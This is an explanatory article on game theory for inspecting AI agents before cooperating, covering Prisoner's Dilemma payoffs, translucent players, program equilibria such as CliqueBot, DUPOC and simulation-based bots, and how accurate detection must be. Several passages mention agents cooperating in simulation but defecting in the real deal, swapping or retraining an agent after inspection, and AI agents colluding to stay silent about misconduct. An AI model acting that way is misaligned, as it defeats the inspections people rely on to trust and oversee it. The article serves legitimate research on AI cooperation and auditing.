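# Inspecting AI systems as a basis for cooperation: interpretability, disclosure and shared weights as partial transparency

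## What does it mean to inspect an AI before cooperating with it?

Inspecting an AI system means examining it to predict its behaviour, and one reason to do so is to decide whether to cooperate with it. The question comes up when AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, deal with one another or with people. Suppose two firms each have an agent, and the agents are about to exchange datasets once. Preparing an accurate dataset costs a firm 1 unit, and receiving one is worth 3. Either agent can instead send a worthless file at no cost. The agents send their files at the same time, no court will enforce the bargain, and the firms do not expect to meet again. However, each firm can learn something beforehand about how the other's agent decides. It may have a copy of the underlying model, have seen the training records, or have tested the agent in trial exchanges.

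Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that people get partial evidence of one another's intentions from tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and that they also use costlier devices, such as contracts and audits, to make their commitments credible. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe the agent will carry out. Software may provide stronger evidence of what it will do, because the decision-maker is a file that someone else can copy, read and run.

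### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The dataset exchange is a case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first known experiment on it in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Sending the accurate dataset counts as cooperating and sending the worthless file as defecting. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

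| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in all four cells follow from two numbers, b and c. In the game Capraro and Halpern (2014) describe in *Translucent Players*, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. Here c = 1 and b = 3. Two cooperators each gain 3 and give up 1, which leaves each with 2. A lone cooperator gives up 1 and gains nothing.

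If firm B cooperates, firm A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. The same reasoning holds for B, so both firms defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A firm that switched to cooperation on its own would fall from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either firm could move from 2 to 3 by cheating. Talking beforehand does not help much, because promises to send good data don't change the payoffs, and each firm knows that the other would gain by breaking its promise.

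The argument assumes that the deal happens only once. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish a defection in later rounds, which makes cooperation much easier to explain. The argument also assumes that B's choice stays the same whatever A decides, and inspection matters because it can make that assumption false.

"Cooperation" here means only the outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, and outsiders may well dislike it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the same game to model collusion, in which two AI agents that should report each other's misconduct both stay silent.

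### Trust games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players risk being exploited at once, but often only one player faces that risk. In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then reward or exploit that reliance. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) takes the standard laboratory version from work by Berg and others in 1995. The first player has a sum of money and sends some fraction of it to the second, and the amount sent is multiplied by a fixed factor on the way. The second player then chooses how much, if anything, to send back.

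*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version with an AI. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage her savings. If Bobble and its AI are honest, the arrangement earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble might have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Once Alice has handed over her savings, Bobble gains more by taking everything than by accepting $25,000. Alice can work this out in advance, so she leaves her money in the bank, and neither of them earns anything.

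The problem is older than computers. The Stanford entry quotes David Hume on two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first has no assurance of getting help in return, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

Inspection has to achieve more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Alice's game. Alice only needs to predict what Bobble's AI will do, because handing over her savings is in her own interest if she is confident enough that it will deal honestly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm that is certain of receiving good data still gets 3 by cheating and only 2 by cooperating. Inspection can therefore support cooperation there only if the partner's behaviour depends in some way on what the partner can find out about the firm.

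### Opaque, transparent and translucent agents

Players are opaque to each other when neither can see how the other will decide. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, observe that game theory has traditionally assumed that if one player changes strategy, the others carry on as before. They call players translucent when a player may believe that, if she changed her strategy, the others would change theirs. In Capraro and Halpern's version, a player who had intended to cooperate but decides to defect believes that, with probability α, the other will notice and defect in response. When α is zero, this is the standard theory.

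The transparent agent, whose policy others can see in full, is at the far end. The term comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who applied it to people whose intentions are fully visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are really like that, although we predict each other well enough to count as translucent. It adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

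Duclaux and colleagues apply the distinction to programs, a term they use broadly to include model weights and company bylaws. With full transparency, each program receives the other's exact program as input. This is the setting of program equilibrium, in which neither owner gains by switching to another program. With partial transparency, a program instead receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. The opponent's real program determines this belief, but two different programs can produce the same belief, in which case the program receiving it cannot tell them apart. With no transparency, the belief is always the same, and the players play the ordinary game. Their examples of partial transparency are an agent that others can question but not open up, and agents that know little more about each other than that they belong to the same model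 family.

Most real AI agents fall somewhere in this middle region. "Partially transparent" and "translucent" mean the same thing.

### A policy and a single action

What the partner sees matters as much as how clearly it sees it. Halpern and Pass begin with two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Each firm discusses the matter privately with its board, and the decision may leak. A leak reveals a single action, the firm's decision to sue or not, but not what the firm would have decided in different circumstances.

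A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions, including in situations that have not yet arisen. Suppose firm B's agent has one of two policies. Under the first, it always sends accurate data. Under the second, it sends accurate data only if its inspection of the partner turns up nothing suspicious. This makes it a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with agents it judges will cooperate with it. Both policies lead to the same action against an honest partner, so a leak of that day's decision would not distinguish them. Yet firm A should respond to them very differently. Against the agent that always cooperates, A earns 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. Against the conditional cooperator, if its inspection never errs, A earns 0 by cheating and 2 by being honest. Firm A can learn which agent it faces only from a signal of the policy.

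A policy can also involve chance. If an agent cooperates nine times in ten, seeing one of its choices in advance would reveal that choice but not the probability that it cooperates. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) therefore considers simulating a player's whole mixed strategy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, a discussion of Gauthier, McClennen (1988) argues that an agent benefits from a visible policy of cooperating, even though it could always gain 1 by defecting at the moment of acting, because others let it into arrangements from which they would exclude a known opportunist. One objection, raised in the Stanford entry, is that others may have no reason to expect a player to carry out a visible intention if it could gain by ignoring it. According to the entry, conditional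 strategies are more convincing when a strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, rather than a resolution that the player forms and may later drop. This description suits software better than people, but it assumes that the program the partner inspected is the one that later makes the deal.

### Kinds of inspection

An inspector can examine an AI system in several ways. Reading the weights means examining the numbers that training sets in the model, which together with the input govern what it computes. Training records, such as the data, code and developer's documentation, show which behaviour the training process encouraged. Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model represents concepts internally and how its internal processes produce its behaviour. Testing means giving the model chosen inputs and observing its outputs. Simulation means running a copy of the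 agent on the exact decision the partner cares about to see what it does.

These methods require different degrees of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows an auditor only to query a system and study its outputs, from white-box access, which opens up the weights and internal activity. Testing is possible with either, but interpretability work on a model's internal mechanisms requires white-box access. The paper classes access to training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because a firm can hand over its agent's weights without disclosing how it trained the agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks levels of access by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, resources aside.

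None of the methods directly reveals the AI's policy. The weights determine a model's responses, but they are billions of numbers, and having them does not tell an inspector what the model will do in a given deal. A test shows behaviour only on the inputs the tester chose. Simulation seems the most direct method, but Kovařík and colleagues have to assume that the AI either does not learn it has been simulated or cannot react to this. An agent that could distinguish the simulation from the actual deal might cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the deal.

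### Inspection as a signal

It therefore helps to think of an inspection as a signal that is sometimes wrong. In the simplest case, the inspector either flags an agent as a likely defector or clears it. Three numbers describe this case. The detection rate, d, is the probability that inspection flags an agent that would defect. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags an agent that would cooperate. The base rate is the share of cooperators among the agents one might face, before inspection.

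Take 100 agents, of which 60 would cooperate and 40 would defect, and an inspection with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. (The figures are only for illustration.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would defect | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Would cooperate | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Before the inspection, a partner picked at random would cooperate with probability 60%. Among the 62 cleared agents, 54 would cooperate, or about 87%. The inspection has helped a good deal, but 8 defectors have got through and 6 honest agents are under suspicion. In general, if p is the base rate, the probability that a cleared agent will cooperate is

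p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The chance that a cleared agent will cooperate depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all agents that would cooperate. If only 20 of the 100 agents would cooperate, the same inspection, with the same error rates, clears 18 cooperators and 16 defectors, so a cleared agent is only slightly more likely to cooperate than to defect.

A high detection rate does not mean much on its own, because an inspector who flags every agent catches all the defectors but learns nothing. Whenever the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, the formula returns the base rate p, and the agents are effectively opaque. Full transparency corresponds to d = 100% and f = 0. In practice, inspectors usually have some degree of suspicion and must choose how much justifies a flag. A lower threshold catches more defectors but also produces more false alarms.

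Both kinds of error can reduce payoffs. In the dataset exchange, a firm that fails to catch a defector and cooperates with it gets −1, instead of the 0 it would get by refusing. After a false alarm, the inspector may defect against an honest conditional cooperator. If that agent sees this coming and defects too, both get 0 instead of 2. Whether an inspection is accurate enough to make cooperation worthwhile therefore depends on these payoffs as well as on the error rates. In Capraro and Halpern's model, α corresponds to the detection rate, and β, the player's belief about how likely others are to cooperate, roughly corresponds to the base rate. The model has no false alarms, since a player who sticks to cooperating is never mistakenly suspected.

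The base rate is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Researchers can estimate d and f by inspecting models whose behaviour they already know, but nobody has comprehensive data on how AI agents would act in future deals. The base rate may also change once inspection becomes common. If partners refuse to deal with flagged agents, a firm has less reason to use an agent that inspection would catch, and more reason to look for one that defects and still passes.

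## Why would readable machines be able to make credible commitments?

If partners refuse to deal with agents that look untrustworthy, a firm can build an agent that actually cooperates with honest partners and let everyone examine it. Researchers in Cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can reach outcomes that are better for all of them, have suggested that AI agents could make believable promises this way. Most of the theory behind this suggestion assumes full transparency.

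### What the field claims

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish two reasons why agents fail to cooperate. They may lack information about each other, in which case better communication can help, or they may fully understand the situation but be unable to make a believable promise or threat. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of the second problem, since both players already know every payoff.

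According to Dafoe and colleagues, a conditional commitment would solve the problem. If firm A in the dataset exchange could bind itself to send good data if and only if firm B does, B would do better by sending good data too. For this to work, B has to know that A cannot back out, and A has to know what B really does, since A's choice depends on it.

Dafoe and colleagues think a single party will usually find such a commitment hard to construct, because the party has to bind itself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. They place their hopes for AI mainly in devices that can bind the party, such as cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. People could delegate sophisticated promises to these devices without needing a court or another central authority.

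The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives more weight to reading. It predicts that credible commitment is likely to change as AI agents become able to modify themselves and verify one another's internal workings. Transparency can prevent a dangerous commitment or make one worthwhile, and the agenda leaves open which effect is stronger. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device. But in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

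The firmest claim is in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), which concludes from a series of mathematical results that "transparency allows for new cooperative equilibria". These equilibria are outcomes that would be stable once agents had reached them. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the results assume rational designers who choose programs for their agents, and do not show how an agent could learn or reason its way to cooperation by itself.

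*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more cautious, saying that AI agents "might also serve as credible commitment devices". They could act on complicated conditions that an ordinary contract would not cover. An AI system could also commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. However, the paper warns that agents may earn little trust by default, because they can deceive people and hide what they do, and their owners can easily create and delete them.

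Of these claims, only the one about equilibria has a proof behind it.

### Programs that recognise a copy

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the theory with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and gets nothing from the other town's clean streets. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's donation. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose that AI systems manage both funds and that their code is public, perhaps because donors insisted on it.

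In the formal version, called a program game, each side submits a program that reads the other program's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge note in *Program Equilibrium*.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described versions of this program, which is now usually called CliqueBot.

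Suppose both firms in the dataset exchange submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs send good data and each firm gets 2. If firm A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects and A gets at most 0. The same is true for B, so neither firm gains by switching. They don't need a court or a second deal to keep each other honest, because a firm can change its action only by changing its program, and the other firm's program reacts to that change.

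This equilibrium breaks easily. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine that someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions defect against each other, even if they differ only in formatting, although each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The charitable funds would probably fail the test too, since each fund's AI may contain code about its own causes. The problem is worse with neural networks, because a little extra training changes the weights even if it changes none of the agent's decisions. Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well, so it can cooperate with more partners. But a firm deciding whether to cooperate mostly cares about what the other agent will do, and two programs can behave the same way even if their code isn't similar.

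### Programs that look for a proof

Barász, Christiano and others proposed FairBot in 2014, a program that tests behaviour directly. As Levine explains, FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot may search forever for a proof, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version with a limit in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). DUPOC checks every possible proof of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

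As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate. Critch and colleagues use the opposite program, CUPOD, to show that the limit k matters. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program whose only instruction is to defect, CUPOD cooperates and loses if k is 10, because proving that the opponent will defect takes more than ten characters. If k is a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

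When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This result is counterintuitive because each program can cooperate only if it proves that the other will. It seems that neither proof could get started, so both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95% of them wrongly predicted that both would defect.

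The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove such a sentence only for statements that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the sentence seems harmless, and one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for every P, including false ones.

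For the two DUPOCs, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that P had a short enough proof.
2. Each program would find the proof during its search and would therefore cooperate.
3. P would then be true.
4. The formal system can check steps 1 to 3 by examining the two programs, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
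6. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it does not guarantee that the proof in step 5 has fewer than k characters. Critch published a bounded version in 2019 that fills this gap when k is large enough. According to Levine, how large k must be for two such programs is an open problem.

This self-fulfilling reasoning can also produce bad outcomes. Two CUPODs with a large k both defect, because the same argument gives them a proof that they will. This happens even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier program, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that before an organisation reveals its internal workings, it should consider switching from cooperating until it learns something bad about its partner to holding back until it has good evidence that the partner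 will cooperate.

They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which is DUPOC with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026. They built a formal system in which exchanging the two words throughout a valid proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs take opposite actions. DUPOC cannot be exploited, so it cannot be the one that cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs of the dataset exchange, DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets −1. The researchers checked the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

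Proof-searching programs do not need to be copies of each other to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe another program, CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". This is close to the conditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues had in mind. For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other instead of getting stuck waiting for the other to commit, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC. But the opponent has to be readable. If its code is too convoluted for DUPOC to complete a proof within the limit, DUPOC defects even if the opponent would have cooperated. Firms that expect to meet DUPOCs therefore have a reason to make their agents easy to verify.

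The first practical difficulty is that trying every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem does not depend on the order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The second difficulty, which is more serious for present AI systems, is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Critch and colleagues think their results may carry over to agents that form beliefs without formal proofs, provided the agents can reason about their own reasoning and the resources it uses, but they have not proved this.

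### Programs that run each other

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it, but if each program began by running the other, neither would ever finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution, a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, say 1%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

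Suppose two of these programs meet. The first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But at each level there is a 1% chance that the program cooperates without running a simulation, so the chain ends after 100 programs on average. The chance that it gets past 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. When the last program cooperates, each program above it copies that choice, including the one that makes the actual deal.

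A firm cannot gain by submitting a different program. Suppose that firm B uses Oesterheld's program, and that firm A submits one that cooperates with probability q when it meets B's program. B cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise copies a run of A's program, so B cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the dataset exchange, A's average payoff is then

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q.

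With ε at 1%, this comes to 0.03 + 1.97q. A program that always cheats earns A only 0.03, and one that always cooperates earns 2. Cooperating earns A more than cheating as long as b(1 − ε) is larger than c, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other side. For these payoffs, ε must be below two thirds. The program still cooperates with a pure defector 1% of the time, so its protection is not quite complete.

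Cooper and colleagues observe that the method in effect turns a single deal into a repeated game inside the programs' computations, where each round has a small chance of being the last. Running a program is much easier than proving theorems about it. The method treats programs the same way if they behave alike, and it works on a neural network that nobody understands, provided the partner has a copy and can run it on the right input. As with any simulation, the agent must also behave as it would in the real deal.

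The method works less well in larger groups. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others 99% of the time starts an average of 1.98 simulations. Each simulated program does the same, so the number of simulations grows instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels of simulation in advance. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of the first entries removed, so it has fewer levels left than the program that started it.

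### The folk theorem: too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can support, a result called a folk theorem after a similar one for repeated games. A combination of payoffs is possible in some program equilibrium if, and only if, it is feasible and gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Feasible means that the players could produce those payoffs by each choosing actions with some probability. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when all the other players try to minimize its payoff.

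In the dataset exchange, each firm can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, and the other firm can hold it to 0 by also defecting, so each firm's minimax payoff is 0. If A sends good data with probability x and B does so with probability y, A's average payoff is 3y − x and B's is 3x − y. All of the following outcomes qualify.

| A sends good data | B sends good data | A's payoff | B's payoff |
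|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| half the time | always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| half the time | half the time | 1 | 1 |
| never | never | 0 | 0 |

The firms can sustain the outcome in the second row if each submits a program that plays its assigned part when the other program has exactly the expected text, and defects otherwise. The arrangement is unfair to A, but if A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 0, so A is better off accepting 0.5.

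Mutual defection can also still be an equilibrium when programs can read each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise remains one, however much or little the programs can see. If firm B submits a program that always defects, firm A can do no better than defect, even with perfect transparency.

The firms therefore have to settle on the same equilibrium. If A submits the program for the first row of the table and B submits the program for the second, neither program matches the text the other checks for. Both defect and both get 0, even though each firm was willing to cooperate on some terms. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each side may choose an equilibrium slightly better for itself, leaving a combination that is not an equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), full mutual transparency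 can make choosing among equilibria very difficult.

Evidence is mixed on which equilibrium agents would reach. Duclaux and colleagues examined a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect, with the same payoffs as the dataset exchange. The equilibria fell into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate. In the second, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and earn 1.5 each on average. In the third, both always defect. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, often with DUPOC alongside simpler cooperative programs.

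This is encouraging, but it may depend on which programs are in the library. DUPOC appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium that Duclaux and colleagues found, and a real population would not contain it unless someone had built it. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection when researchers tried them on program games. The theorems show that cooperation can be stable among readable programs, but not that developers or the training process will find the programs that make it stable.

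### What the theorems assume

In a program game, each program receives the other's complete and correct text, and that text determines what the other program does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that such full transparency is rare in practice. Even if developers published an AI agent's weights, a partner would usually see only part of the program, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory, the tools it can use and sometimes a person who approves its decisions.

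The theory also assumes that the program does not change between the reading and the deal. In a program game, a firm submits a program that then plays for it, and the rules do not let the firm withdraw the program after its partner has read it. The partner learns the firm's policy by reading the program, but the firm is committed to that policy only because of this rule. Outside the model, a firm could show its partner an honest agent and then send a different one to make the deal. It could also retrain the agent before the deal or overrule it at the last moment.

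For this reason, readability alone does not make a machine's promises credible. The devices that Dafoe and colleagues list could supply what is missing. For example, trusted hardware might show a partner which program is running, and a smart contract might carry out the program's decision before anyone can interfere. Clifton expects an AI agent's ability to modify itself to affect commitment. Without such devices, this ability is as much a problem as a help, because the agent can adopt a cooperative policy before an inspection and drop it afterwards.

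Preventing a firm from changing its agent's policy to cheat also prevents it from correcting mistakes in that policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene, which gives the owners of AI systems a reason to hand over more decisions to them.

The theory also assumes that each side can read the other's program. Suppose that firm A can read B's program but B's program cannot read A's. B's program then cannot respond to what A has submitted, so A gains 1 by defecting, whatever B does. B can predict this, so it defects too. One-way access is enough in a trust game such as Alice's. If she can read Bobble's assistant and know that the company will not change it, Bobble earns money only if the assistant is honest.

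### Does ordinary game theory already assume transparency?

Critch and colleagues argue that ordinary game theory implicitly relies on assumptions like these, which may seem too demanding for a theory based on them to be of much use. To play a Nash equilibrium, the players must have correct expectations of each other, and it is not obvious how they form these in a game they play only once. If a mediator recommends an equilibrium, the first player has a reason to follow the recommendation only if it expects the second to follow it, and the second player's reason depends in turn on what it expects of the first.

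Critch and colleagues suppose that the players break this circle by discussing their plans until each knows accurately what the other will do, giving up some privacy in the process. They then ask why the players should not use the same process to adopt cooperative policies like DUPOC's and show them to each other, which would let them do better than a Nash equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues conclude that settings transparent enough for Nash equilibrium might often be transparent enough for commitments. They limit the argument to institutions and to software that can change its own structure.

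They also sketch how two institutions might do this. Each would first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Each institution's representatives would then inspect the other's rules, culture and staff, and both institutions would sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The document gives each institution the knowledge its policy requires, but it is not a contract and neither side can enforce it.

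The argument is weakest for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a firm can play its Nash equilibrium strategy without knowing anything about the other firm. We therefore can't infer from mutual defection how transparent two firms were to each other. The argument is stronger for games with several equilibria, such as Chicken, where the players need accurate expectations of each other.

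Even in those games, predicting an action can take much less information than knowing a policy. Drivers expect oncoming cars to keep to the correct side of the road because they have seen thousands of cars do so, though they know very little about how any particular driver would behave in other circumstances. Critch and colleagues quote the game theorist Hervé Moulin, who mentions observing past outcomes as another way for players to form consistent beliefs. Such a history may be enough to support an equilibrium even if no player can see another's policy.

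A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma also needs stronger evidence than a promise to follow a Nash equilibrium. Once both players expect the equilibrium, neither can gain by departing from it, so a sincere announcement may be convincing enough. But a firm that announces a cooperative policy can gain by abandoning it after its partner has decided, so the partner needs to see the policy and know that it will stay in place. The two institutions with their signed document have the same problem, because either could pass the inspection, sign, and then replace the rules or people the inspectors saw.

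## How often must inspection catch a defector for cooperation to pay?

In the dataset exchange, cooperation can pay even if inspection catches only one defector in three. The theorems about readable programs assume that each firm sees the other's policy perfectly, but the risk that a partner will notice a planned defection may be enough to deter it. The one-in-three figure assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest agent and that the partner is otherwise certain to cooperate. Without these assumptions the figure rises, and a firm that could lose much more than it could gain may need inspection that catches over 99% of defectors.

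### A partner who may notice

Suppose that firm B plans to send good data, but will send a worthless file if it notices in time that firm A's agent is going to cheat. B notices with probability d. If A cooperates, it gets 2. If A cheats, it gets 3 when B fails to notice and 0 when B notices, which comes to 3(1 − d) on average. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3(1 − d), or

d ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

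The same steps give a threshold of c/b, where b is the benefit and c is the cost. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 does not change this threshold.

Halpern and Pass derive a condition of this form for their two firms, which are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward and imposes a large penalty on the other firm, and each firm believes that the other would respond to a leak by suing too. Neither sues if the probability of a leak multiplied by the penalty exceeds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, the leak probability must exceed one third, as in the dataset exchange. If the penalty is 100, it only has to exceed 1%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

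Their main theorem shows that translucency rules out little when players may hold any beliefs about how others would react. A strategy is *minimax dominated* if some other strategy does better in its worst case than this one does in its best case. Rational players who expect everyone else to stay rational can use any strategy that survives the repeated removal of minimax dominated ones. In the dataset exchange, a cheat gets 0 at worst and an honest firm gets 2 at best, so honesty survives. Cheating also survives, so predicting which one a firm will choose requires estimating how likely its partner is to notice.

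Capraro and Halpern include such an estimate in α, the chance that the partner notices a switch to defection, and combine it with β, the chance that the partner would otherwise cooperate. A player who cooperates always pays c and receives b with probability β, so the average payoff is βb − c. A player who defects pays nothing and gets (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

If α is the detection rate, the dataset exchange has these thresholds:

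| Chance that the partner would cooperate | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 40% | 83% |
| below 33% | no rate is enough |

Detection deters a defector only by making its partner withdraw cooperation it would otherwise have given, so the deterrent is weaker when the partner would have cooperated less anyway.

Both probabilities are the player's own beliefs, and Capraro and Halpern stress that their result does not depend on what the partner would actually do. Whether inspection deters a player therefore depends on how likely the player thinks it is to catch a defector, not on how likely it actually is.

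### Larger groups and human players

Capraro and Halpern apply the same reasoning to other social dilemmas, games in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but the only equilibrium is for all to defect. In the Public Goods game, each of N players has a dollar and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. Every dollar in the pool pays ρ to each player, where ρ is less than 1, so a contributor loses money on its own contribution. Contributing everything is rational when

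αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the product αβ must be at least 0.5 with three players but only 0.1 with eleven. A larger group has more people who might notice a player holding back and stop contributing themselves.

A larger group has the opposite effect in Bertrand Competition, where N firms sell the same product and the one with the lowest price makes the whole sale. Cooperating here is price-fixing, with each firm charging the highest price buyers will accept, H, instead of the lowest permitted price, L. A single firm can undercut the rest, so a firm gains from cooperating only if all the others do too. Capraro and Halpern show that if each rival cooperates with probability β, cooperation is irrational when β^(N − 1) is below L/H, however good detection is. If β is 80% and L is a fifth of H, this happens with nine or more firms.

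The remaining example is the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travellers each claim compensation between L and H dollars for identical damaged suitcases. If the claims differ, the airline pays both the lower amount, plus a bonus for the traveller who claimed less and minus the same sum for the other. Cooperating means claiming H. When α is at least one half, this is rational if the bonus is at most β(H − L)/(1 − αβ). With claims between $2 and $100, an α of 50% and a β of 60%, the bonus can be as large as $84.

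Capraro and Halpern then compare the model with experiments on people. If a population contains players with a wide range of values for α and β, the model reproduces six patterns from the experimental literature, including the opposite effects of group size. It also explains why people cooperate more as b grows relative to c. In one experiment with b ten times c, close to 80% of participants cooperated. Quantal response equilibrium, a rival theory in which players make random mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, cannot predict a cooperation rate above 50%, because defecting always has the higher payoff. A theory by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also fits all six patterns.

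Shafir and Tversky's findings support translucency more directly. About 90% of people defected in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Players who have already chosen cannot change their choice in response to a defection they notice, so the model predicts that everyone who knows the other player's choice will defect.

The comparison tests only the direction of the change in cooperation, since nobody had measured what the participants believed about α. They were also playing anonymously through computers, so their partners had no real chance of noticing anything. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they don't apply. A firm choosing an agent for a valuable deal would have more reason than these participants to find out how often the inspection errs instead of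 relying on such beliefs.

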